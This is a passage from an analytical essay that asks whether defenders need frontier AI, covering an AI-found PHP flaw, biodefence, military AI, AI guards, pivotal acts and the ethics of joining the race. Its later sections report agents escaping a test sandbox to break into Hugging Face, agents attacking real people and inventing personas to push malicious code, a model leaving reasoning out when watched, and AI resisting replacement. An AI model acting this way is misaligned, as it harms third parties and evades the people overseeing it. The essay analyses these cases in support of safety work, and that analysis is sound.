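OpenAI reached a similar point in September. The company announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

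Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI released the model widely, with stronger safeguards against harmful use. It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic widened access to its own models in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers of vetted users, with the fewest restrictions for those who test power grids, flight systems and bank transfers.

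The two companies made their announcements only five months apart. A restricted release by one company can therefore give defenders a head start, but the company cannot decide how long that head start lasts.

### The PHP flaws

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers patched two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

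@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* ("Are PHP's Critical Flaws Only 'the Beginning'?") recounts that a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, the possible fixes risked breaking other software, and the team could not agree on one. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit. Calif's researchers used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, though a person chose where to look. On 11 August they reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day.

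| Step | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and a working attack | 30 July to 11 August | 12 days |
| Patch | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Installation by selected hosting companies that update PHP for customers | 21 to 23 October | 96 per cent of sites |
| Installation on cloud servers whose owners do their own updates | 21 October to 4 November | 23 per cent of sites |

The last two rows come from IPinfo, which tracked sites that ran supported versions of PHP and had not yet updated on 22 October. Some servers receive a fix without changing the version number they display, so the true shares of fixed sites may be higher. Sites running older versions were slower to update. Of about 265,000 such sites, only 2.8 per cent visibly moved to a fixed version within two weeks.

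The developers had planned to publish the patch on 22 October, but details leaked about two days earlier. Ondřej Surý, who prepares PHP packages for two popular versions of Linux, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that people then began using AI to search for the flaws, and that waiting was no longer safe. The team published a day early. By then a security company had released software containing the fix, which attackers could study. Amazon later traced the first attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the patch.

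The attacks that followed did less harm than many people expected. The internet company Cloudflare recorded millions of suspicious requests. But Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* ("PHP2Shell Through the Eyes of Webglobe's CTO"), which a hosting company sponsored, explains that the requests that host received were mostly scans for vulnerable servers. PHP's security team found that none of the exploits circulating just after the announcement worked. The first confirmed break-ins, on 24 October, were into decoys that researchers had set up.

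Hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes a network with ties to the American government where an intruder stole a password from a firewall's management server and used it to target every user account. A patch cannot undo such a theft, but three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. It is not publicly known how much AI helped the intruders.

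This outcome was partly luck. An attacker has to fit the exploit to the exact version and build of PHP on each server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). That slowed attackers in October, but AI models are getting better at solving tedious technical problems of this kind. The servers that went unpatched this time may not have the same protection against the next flaw.

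### What a head start is worth

PHP's defenders had 67 days between Calif's report and the first known attack attempt. This head start was valuable, because without it attackers might have had a working exploit for two months while no patch existed. But the patch took 71 days to produce, which left no time to install it before the first known attempt.

A longer head start matters most for software that somebody maintains, but slowly. A few more weeks would have let the PHP team publish its patch before the first attempted attack. The extra time would have done little for a forgotten server whose owner never installs updates, and a hosting company that updates every site in two days needs only a short lead once the patch exists.

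Open-weight models limit how long the head start can last, because anyone can run them without a company's vetting or monitoring. If the British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag also holds for hacking, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April abilities between August and November. That is too soon to fix most of the flaws on the May list. The lag could be longer for hacking than for other skills, but Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models.

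*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, says that publishing a technology helps defenders less when solutions are hard to spread. If a developer releases a model that finds software flaws, attackers can use it immediately, but defenders may need months to protect systems against the flaws it finds.

Faster patching can substitute for a longer lead over attackers. If the PHP team had needed 30 days to patch instead of 71, it would have gained as much time as if attackers' models had been 41 days further behind. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Hiring more people there would cost very little compared with training a new frontier model.

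### Three claims about what defenders need

People who cite software security as a reason to keep building AI often fail to separate three claims. One, that defenders benefit from the best existing models, has strong support. Models found flaws in Firefox and PHP that people had missed or failed to take seriously during years of inspection, and companies that controlled their own code fixed many of them quickly. A government that banned defenders from using such models would leave attackers with an advantage.

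The claim that *defenders need access before attackers* has good but narrower support. Early access helps when defenders can finish a patch and get it installed before attackers catch up, and the PHP case shows how little time they may have. However, the claim is about who gets a model first, so a company can act on it by giving defenders a finished model months before anyone else, without starting work on the next one. A longer delay before public release would give defenders more time but cost the company some sales.

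The evidence is weakest for the claim that defenders need someone to keep building more capable AI. The best argument for it is that a new model may find flaws its predecessor missed, as the Firefox figures suggest. If attackers get such a model and defenders don't, defenders won't learn of those flaws from their old model. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the danger is also greatest when each side can find about half the flaws, so stopping progress at that point would leave software most at risk.

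However, defenders can keep getting better at finding flaws even if AI stops improving. They can run the same model for longer and on more code, and check new programs before release. At present, they lack the capacity to deal with the flaws they have already found. The PHP attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", one level below Critical. A more capable model would have found more flaws for the same small team to fix.

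The claim also depends on premise 1. If a rival will build better models anyway, defenders will eventually need better models too. If everyone paused, attackers' models would also stop improving, and defenders could work through the backlog. So in software, premise 3 gives a country a reason to keep up with a rival that is building, but doesn't justify rejecting a pause that the rival would keep.

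Defenders need AI comparable to that of a rival that keeps building, but not necessarily equal to it. They can read their own source code, which attackers usually cannot do when the software is closed, and they can test a program before anyone can attack it. Once a patch removes a flaw from a server, even a better model cannot exploit that flaw. But these advantages would not make up for an unlimited gap in AI capability, and nobody has measured how large a gap they could cover.

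### Whether the defender's model creates the attacker's

Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting on its own, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains. Anthropic did not train it specifically for security work. A company that trains a model to program better is therefore likely to make it better at hacking too. Leaving aside AI agents that attack third parties on their own, human attackers can gain this ability by stealing the model, imitating it through distillation, getting around its safeguards or waiting for a competitor's version.

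The discovery of the PHP flaw was not purely a gain for defence, because AI arguably created part of the danger that it then helped to remove. The Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik said the flaw had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*). Without recent models, the flaw might have stayed harmless for years instead of becoming an emergency that took government websites offline.

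Defenders of frontier development can answer that software was dangerous long before advanced AI. The Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges used four zero-days that people had found. Intelligence agencies may already have known about some of the old flaws Mythos uncovered, and fixing those improves security whatever attackers do next. This is a good answer for flaws that skilled people could already exploit, but a much weaker one for flaws like PHP's, which became useful to attackers only because models improved.

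If a model appears close to the limit of what it can usefully do in a field, the leading developer's advantage over its followers shrinks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. In software, it could eventually favour defence, because a program has a finite number of flaws and defenders can remove them, but programs that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

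Some defensive work gives attackers very little. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that rewriting code to remove flaws, or moving it to a language that prevents common memory errors, is not an offensive act. Anthropic has also used Claude to look for code that outsiders can reach but don't need to. The company argues in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* that closing off such code protects against every unknown flaw in it at once. After one report from this work, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, made about 20 per cent of its code unreachable to anyone who has not logged in.

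This is close to the purely defensive armament that Jervis hoped for. A rival government can read the new version of OpenSSH, see that it contains no weapon, and install it on its own servers.

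## Defence against weapons and uncontrolled AI

The code that OpenSSH's developers closed off is safe from attackers of any skill, and some defences against disease work in the same way. A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles, whether the germs on them evolved naturally or were engineered with the best AI available. Premise 3, that only comparable AI can defend against advanced AI, is weakest where a physical barrier is enough. It is more plausible for weapons that act faster than people can, and for AI that has escaped its developers' control.

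### Biological attack

A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when *R* falls below 1, so defenders have to prevent a share of infections larger than 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 3, they have to prevent more than 67 per cent. Air filters that halved transmission and masks that halved it again would prevent 75 per cent and end the outbreak, even if nobody had identified the germ. If *R* is 15, roughly the figure for measles, the same measures would reduce *R* only to 3.75.

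These defences mostly need money and preparation, and some gaps in them can be identified without AI. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year.

DNA screening is a more mixed case. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rework known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the reworked toxins most likely to function. The team did need the kind of AI an attacker would use to find this gap, but it used specialised tools that were already freely available. Better software also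 doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen their orders.

AI could also speed up vaccine development, though design is already the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome's publication. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of those days. Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing, which AI can probably shorten but not skip.

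Barriers and vaccines work best together. Suppose there are 1,000 infections and the number doubles every three days, as it did in some cities early in the covid pandemic. It would pass a billion in about 60 days, before any vaccine was ready. An international vaccine coalition has set a target of developing a new vaccine in 100 days. If masks and filters stretched the doubling time to 30 days, there would be about 10,000 infections after 100 days and 2.6 million after 340. Earlier detection also helps. With a doubling time of three days, a week's extra warning means a fifth as many infections when the response begins, and software that picks out unfamiliar genes in sewage could provide some of that warning.

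Whether defence can keep pace with attackers depends on which defence a country chooses. An attacker with better AI might produce new germs faster than anyone can produce vaccines, or release several at once. Designing a germ that passes through a good filter would be much harder. Attackers still seem to have the advantage in biology, but largely because few buildings have such filters and few countries have enough masks. A government worried about AI-designed diseases could fix much of these shortages without training another frontier model.

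### Military AI

Some combat happens too fast for a person to react. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that fire at incoming missiles without a human order, because a missile skimming the sea may be only seconds away. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by the American military research agency DARPA. A defence in which people aimed every gun would probably fail against hundreds of drones that attacked together and chose their own targets.

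But an air force that would lose a dogfight against AI pilots can bomb their airfield, jam their communications or shoot from farther away. By its own count, Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, had used missiles and fairly simple sea drones to sink or disable about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet by early 2024. Ukraine and Russia have also each hung nets over roads to catch the other's drones. A country needs comparable AI where the enemy's system acts faster than people can and there is no slower target, such as a base, a factory or a supply line, to attack instead. An enemy's large general lead in AI could still matter, because it might improve the enemy's planning, factories and weapons all at once.

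Nuclear weapons deter the worst case, an attack on a country's survival, as long as an enemy can't disarm the country first. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from conquest and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, because the expected loss is 20. The threat is much less believable when the stakes are small. If the attacker wants only an island and puts the chance of retaliation at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1, and it may well go ahead. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none.

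Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor defence against AI-assisted blockades, raids and sabotage, and most countries have none. For these threats, premise 3 gives armies a good reason to adopt AI for particular jobs, but it gives a nuclear power much less reason to fear conquest if it comes second in developing advanced AI.

### Trustworthy AI as a guard

Deterrence also requires an enemy with something to lose. An AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would have no capital city to threaten, and its pursuers might be unable to find it. Many researchers expect that people will need trustworthy AI to detect and contain a system like this.

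The amount of work is one reason. After several of its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person reading 100 records a day would need about 370 working years to review those 9.2 million.

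In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, asked whether a responsible group that already had AGI under control could protect the world from an uncontrolled AGI that somebody else built later. He was pessimistic, partly because destruction is easier than protection. Defenders have to keep billions of people supplied with food, power and clean air, while a hostile AI may need none of these. Responsible owners also obey the law, so they wouldn't let their AGI search strangers' computers or take them over, though an uncontrolled AGI could do both. And if the owners didn't fully trust their AGI, they would slow it down by checking its plans.

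As in software, an attacker needs only one success, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. The same post argues that if AI clearly favoured defence in the most important fields, the world might depend less on pauses that are hard to negotiate.

Byrnes's pessimism is most convincing if an uncontrolled AGI can do enormous harm with few resources. A responsible group that built AGI first might have thousands of times as many chips and the help of governments, and could use its lead to develop filters, vaccines and secure software. These defences would have to be in place before an attack, so the problem of slow patching would recur on a larger scale.

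### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had to defend itself against AI agents that no person was directing. OpenAI was testing how well its models, with reduced safeguards, could exploit software flaws. The test ran on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out, communicated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

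The New Indian Express reported that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents reached some private data and passwords, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports part of premise 3. An AI system that sorts security warnings helped reveal the break-in, and AI models then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack and blocked the requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

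The defender therefore needed a capable model but not the best one, because it knew its own systems and could shut parts of them down. However, GLM-5.2 helped only after the break-in, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than destroy anything or hide for months.

Having better AI did not make OpenAI quicker to notice the attack. In late May, some of its staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how extensive this activity was. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and it took another day to connect the two. OpenAI now says, sensibly, that safeguards must operate at the speed of the agents, but its main problem in May was that a warning didn't reach the right people.

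Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval.

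A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of its first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Ordinary caution was enough against one of the most capable models in existence. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, and a maintainer who gets hundreds of persuasive requests a day would be easier to wear down.

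The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a form they should not have, and worked around limits on access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. It has since restricted internet access during testing, and the White House now requires AI companies to notify anyone their models affect in this way.

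### When the guard is the danger

Most of these incidents happened in tests, and the companies and AISI run such tests partly to learn what safeguards a model needs. Work meant for defence put other people at risk, because the AI that misbehaved was the one a defender would want to use as a guard.

A guard can be worth having even if it is not perfectly safe. Suppose an uncontrolled AI has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, a guard would prevent a share *k* of such catastrophes, and the guard has a separate probability *g* of causing one itself. The guard lowers the total danger only if

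*g* < *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

If *p* is 10 per cent and the guard prevents 80 per cent of catastrophes, *g* has to be below about 8 per cent. The right side can never exceed *p*, so even a guard that always worked would have to be safer than the AI it guarded against. A developer who hurried to build a guard using its rival's methods would probably fail this test.

It is also hard to tell how trustworthy a guard is. AISI later recreated its July exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, according to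 The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A model's good answers to questions about harm are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill this text with unrelated words and still answer correctly. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions, it left out much of its reasoning, especially when it had information that someone was monitoring it. OpenAI is trying a method called "confessions", which rewards a model separately for admitting how it did a task. The admissions have been overwhelmingly truthful in tests so far, but a guard must also be reliable in untested situations.

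A second model is a useful check only if its faults differ from the first model's. If each independently misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions, both will miss 0.25 per cent. If they share training and blind spots, both may miss the full 5 per cent. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's records has this weakness, although outside investigators can reduce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that September's accord calls for independent audits and for controls that keep models from hacking in unintended ways. The audits could also reduce the weakness.

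A weaker model may make a better guard. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberately hidden flaws, and used the less capable GPT-3.5 to pick out suspicious ones for people to check. They trusted GPT-3.5 because it was too limited to plan a deception. This goes against premise 3, since GPT-3.5 was useful partly because it was not comparable to GPT-4. But the researchers also controlled GPT-4 and could reject anything it wrote, and nobody would have that control over an AI that had already escaped.

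### Pivotal acts

If guarding against uncontrolled AI is this hard, the first developer with safe AGI might try to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a single large step of this kind a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that destroys the specialised chips everyone else would need.

*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes and rejects the argument that the first developer of safe AGI should use it to disable other projects by force. The first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction if its makers are not extremely careful. The second is that if the first safe developer lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. Critch accepts both premises, but revises the second so that the world, rather than one company, lets the other projects continue.

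The second premise is stronger than it may look because small risks add up. The table assumes that each project has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous AI, and that any such AI causes a catastrophe unless defenders contain it.

| Projects | Share of uncontrolled AIs that defenders contain | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 87 per cent |
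| 10 | 90 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 | 99 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 | None | 18 per cent |

Closing nine of the ten projects gives as much protection as a defence that works nine times out of ten. A pivotal act will be more tempting to someone who shares Byrnes's pessimism than to someone who thinks such a defence is achievable and so has little need for the act.

Critch objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the developer need not do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, it can show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology. He agrees that humanity should have ways to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but does not want AGI developers to be the ones planning to use them. An AI that invades other people's property is frightening even when it works as intended, and its makers might wrongly believe that it does.

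He argues that even just intending to shut down everyone else does harm. Staff move between companies, so rivals will hear of the plan and fear for their projects and even their own safety. They will then work faster and take more risks. In terms of Armstrong's model, the plan raises enmity, which makes each team cut its precautions.

Supporters of pivotal acts answer that Critch is too hopeful about the outsiders. One commenter on his post agreed that such plans have serious drawbacks but wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, people consider force because they expect governments to ignore the evidence. Governments have since responded to the 2026 incidents with a voluntary accord and a duty to notify victims, but these measures fall far short of control over every dangerous project. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes instead that many actors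 reach a safe outcome through many smaller steps. Yudkowsky doubted that one of Critch's examples, an "AI immune system", could avoid steps that go beyond what politics currently allows.

Part of the dispute is over what the term means. A comment on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* distinguishes taking permanent control of the world from preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Many governments could achieve the second aim by jointly inspecting chips. A developer that pursued it alone and by force would need something close to permanent control, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop that developer first.

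### Developing defences selectively

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to strengthen defence without giving anyone such power. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not hand more power to central authorities. He sees the two conditions as linked because free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

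Air filters, vaccines and secure software fit this description well. Weapons fit it less well, because a country that builds one to repel an invader may later use it in a different war. Powerful general-purpose AI is the hardest case, since the same model can help both sides. Buterin's proposal therefore keeps the most persuasive part of premise 3, that people need better technology to be safe, without implying that they need the most powerful AI as soon as possible.

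*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the proposal relies on builders following its criteria, and on later generations continuing to admire them for it, even when other work pays better. Governments could make defensive work more profitable by buying filters and masks or funding open-source security, but that would bring back some of the central authority Buterin distrusts.

Buterin's examples of past successes are also open to question. In a 2023 essay, he argued that each generation of technology tends to fix the problems of the one before, as happened with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. But those problems grew over years, and an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no time to respond. Buterin has allowed for this possibility. He also proposes legal liability for AI developers and users, as well as a "soft pause" built into hardware that could cut the world's computing power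 by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025). The pause would give defenders time to catch up, but many countries and chip makers would have to agree to it beforehand.

### When coming second is fatal

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. If the first powerful AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a country that builds its own afterwards is too late to defend itself, but if a later AI can still provide a defence, coming second isn't a disaster. People who make the defensive argument often use premise 2 to show that losing would be a disaster and premise 3 to show that building AI is a defence, without checking that both premises can be true at once.

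Premises 2 and 3 can both be true if what matters is how far the second country trails the first. Let *L* be that lag in months, and *W* the longest lag at which the second country's AI would still arrive in time to protect it. The second country is safe if *L* is less than *W*. If *W* is six months, a country three months behind can defend itself, but one two years behind cannot. Premise 2 is then true for a country that gave up long ago, and premise 3 for one that stayed close.

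This version supports keeping up, which is a weaker goal than winning. American companies have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If *W* were six months, American companies could stop for nearly 13 months while Chinese companies carried on at full speed, and the United States could still defend itself. If *W* were one month, they could stop for nearly eight months. Nobody knows the value of *W*, and a very fast takeoff might shrink it to days, so a cautious government would want a wide margin, though not necessarily the largest possible lead.

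If *W* is one month, China cannot protect itself by staying seven months behind the United States. It has to overtake the leader, sabotage it or reach an agreement with it. If *W* is a year, China is already close enough to defend itself and has less reason to fear an American lead. A shorter *W* therefore strengthens the case for an American lead but also makes that lead look more dangerous to China.

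Both premises could also hold if advanced AI is like nuclear weapons, which gave their owners an overwhelming advantage over countries without them but led to a stand-off between countries that had them. Each country would then need its own advanced AI, but not necessarily before the others. The stand-off would not protect any country from an AI that its makers could not control.

Premises 2 and 3 may also apply to different opponents. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first misaligned AIs that try to seize power may be no stronger than the people and systems opposing them. An AI that developers are about to replace might act on a small chance of success, because waiting would leave it with none. Guards of similar or even lesser ability could cope with such an AI, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's agents. A much more capable AI a few years later might still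 be decisive. Premise 3 would then be a reason for developers to build and test guards for existing systems, and premise 2 would be a reason not to create the later AI until those guards have proved effective.

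## Joining the race to make it safer

The companies that train the most capable models are well placed to develop safeguards for them. A developer who fears advanced AI but accepts premise 1, that rivals will build it anyway, may therefore join the race. Anthropic is the best-known example. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company concedes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

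### The case for being at the frontier

Researchers can study some dangers only in capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people much or act coherently on their own. He compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Anthropic also hopes to change how its competitors behave, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to attract staff. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.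 Anthropic also lobbies for safety laws and supported SB 53, which California passed in 2025.

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. His argument doesn't need premise 2, because a company can set an example without winning a decisive advantage. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for companies that are behind. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

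Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is a poor trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

Some safety work does not require training frontier models. Redwood Research tested safeguards for GPT-4 without building a competing model, and METR evaluates models that other organizations develop. But outsiders need the developer's permission for much of this work, and they cannot make the developer wait or change how it trains its next model.

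### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can also pause to do safety work, giving up some of its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of its closest rival, measured in progress at its own normal pace. If the rival works at the same pace, the developer can pause for six months before the rival catches up. If the rival is 1.5 times as fast, the pause can last only four months (6 ÷ 1.5). The faster rival also gains half a month on the developer for every month that both work, so the lead shrinks even if the developer never pauses.

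| Months before the developer stops | Lead at that point | Longest pause before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 9 | 1.5 months | 1 month |
| 12 | None | None |

This is a reason to use the lead early, but Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports waiting, because researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. In this example, waiting nine months is better only if a month of safety research would then be more than four times as valuable as it is now.

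Using up the whole lead is also risky, because in Armstrong's model two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions. If the developer wanted to keep two months of its lead, it could stop for only about 2.7 months.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A late release mainly loses a company customers, because the company can still use the finished model internally and continue developing the next one.

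The company also lost development time when it later postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic Postpones Pretraining of Its Next AI Model by at Least Six Weeks"), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. It is also tightening protection of its model weights, and smaller-scale research continues.

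*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. The American companies could therefore delay for much longer together than any one of them could alone without losing its lead.

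Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals cannot check the delay, so they have little reason to slow down in response.

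### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The moral argument behind joining is much older than AI. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out that the project will go ahead anyway.

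Glover separates this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each plainly harms somebody. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that imperceptible shares of a harm must count. By the same reasoning, a company responsible for 2 per cent of the danger from AI can't dismiss its share as too small to matter.

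The bean example doesn't rebut the scientist's argument, though, because a bandit who stays at home saves the village 100 beans, but a scientist who refuses the work and is replaced doesn't change the weapons programme.

One reply is to refuse to join regardless of the result. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, and even triumph, but not through him. Glover is unwilling to treat this as an absolute rule. Someone who always follows it may be putting their own clean record above other people's lives.

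In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case that is closer to Anthropic's. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in weapons research, which he abhors. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell him to take it. Williams thought utilitarians reached this answer too easily, because they ignore how closely George's convictions are tied to who he is. That is a serious consideration for an engineer deciding where to work, but it is less relevant to whether a company should exist.

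The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. This applies to AI companies because each is the "someone else" that the others say would build advanced AI anyway. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little, but the race continues only because all five act on that reasoning.

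Refusing to take part can also have effects beyond the project itself. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the bomb project went on without him. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences for that work.

### What a newcomer adds

The strength of the argument depends on how fully others would replace the newcomer. When an engineer turns down a job at a large AI company, the company can usually hire another well-qualified applicant, so replacement is nearly complete. A new company would probably be replaced only in part. If chip makers sell everything they can produce, competitors would otherwise have bought its chips, but some of its investors might have put their money into something other than AI. Replacement is weakest for a company that does something nobody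 else would have done for years.

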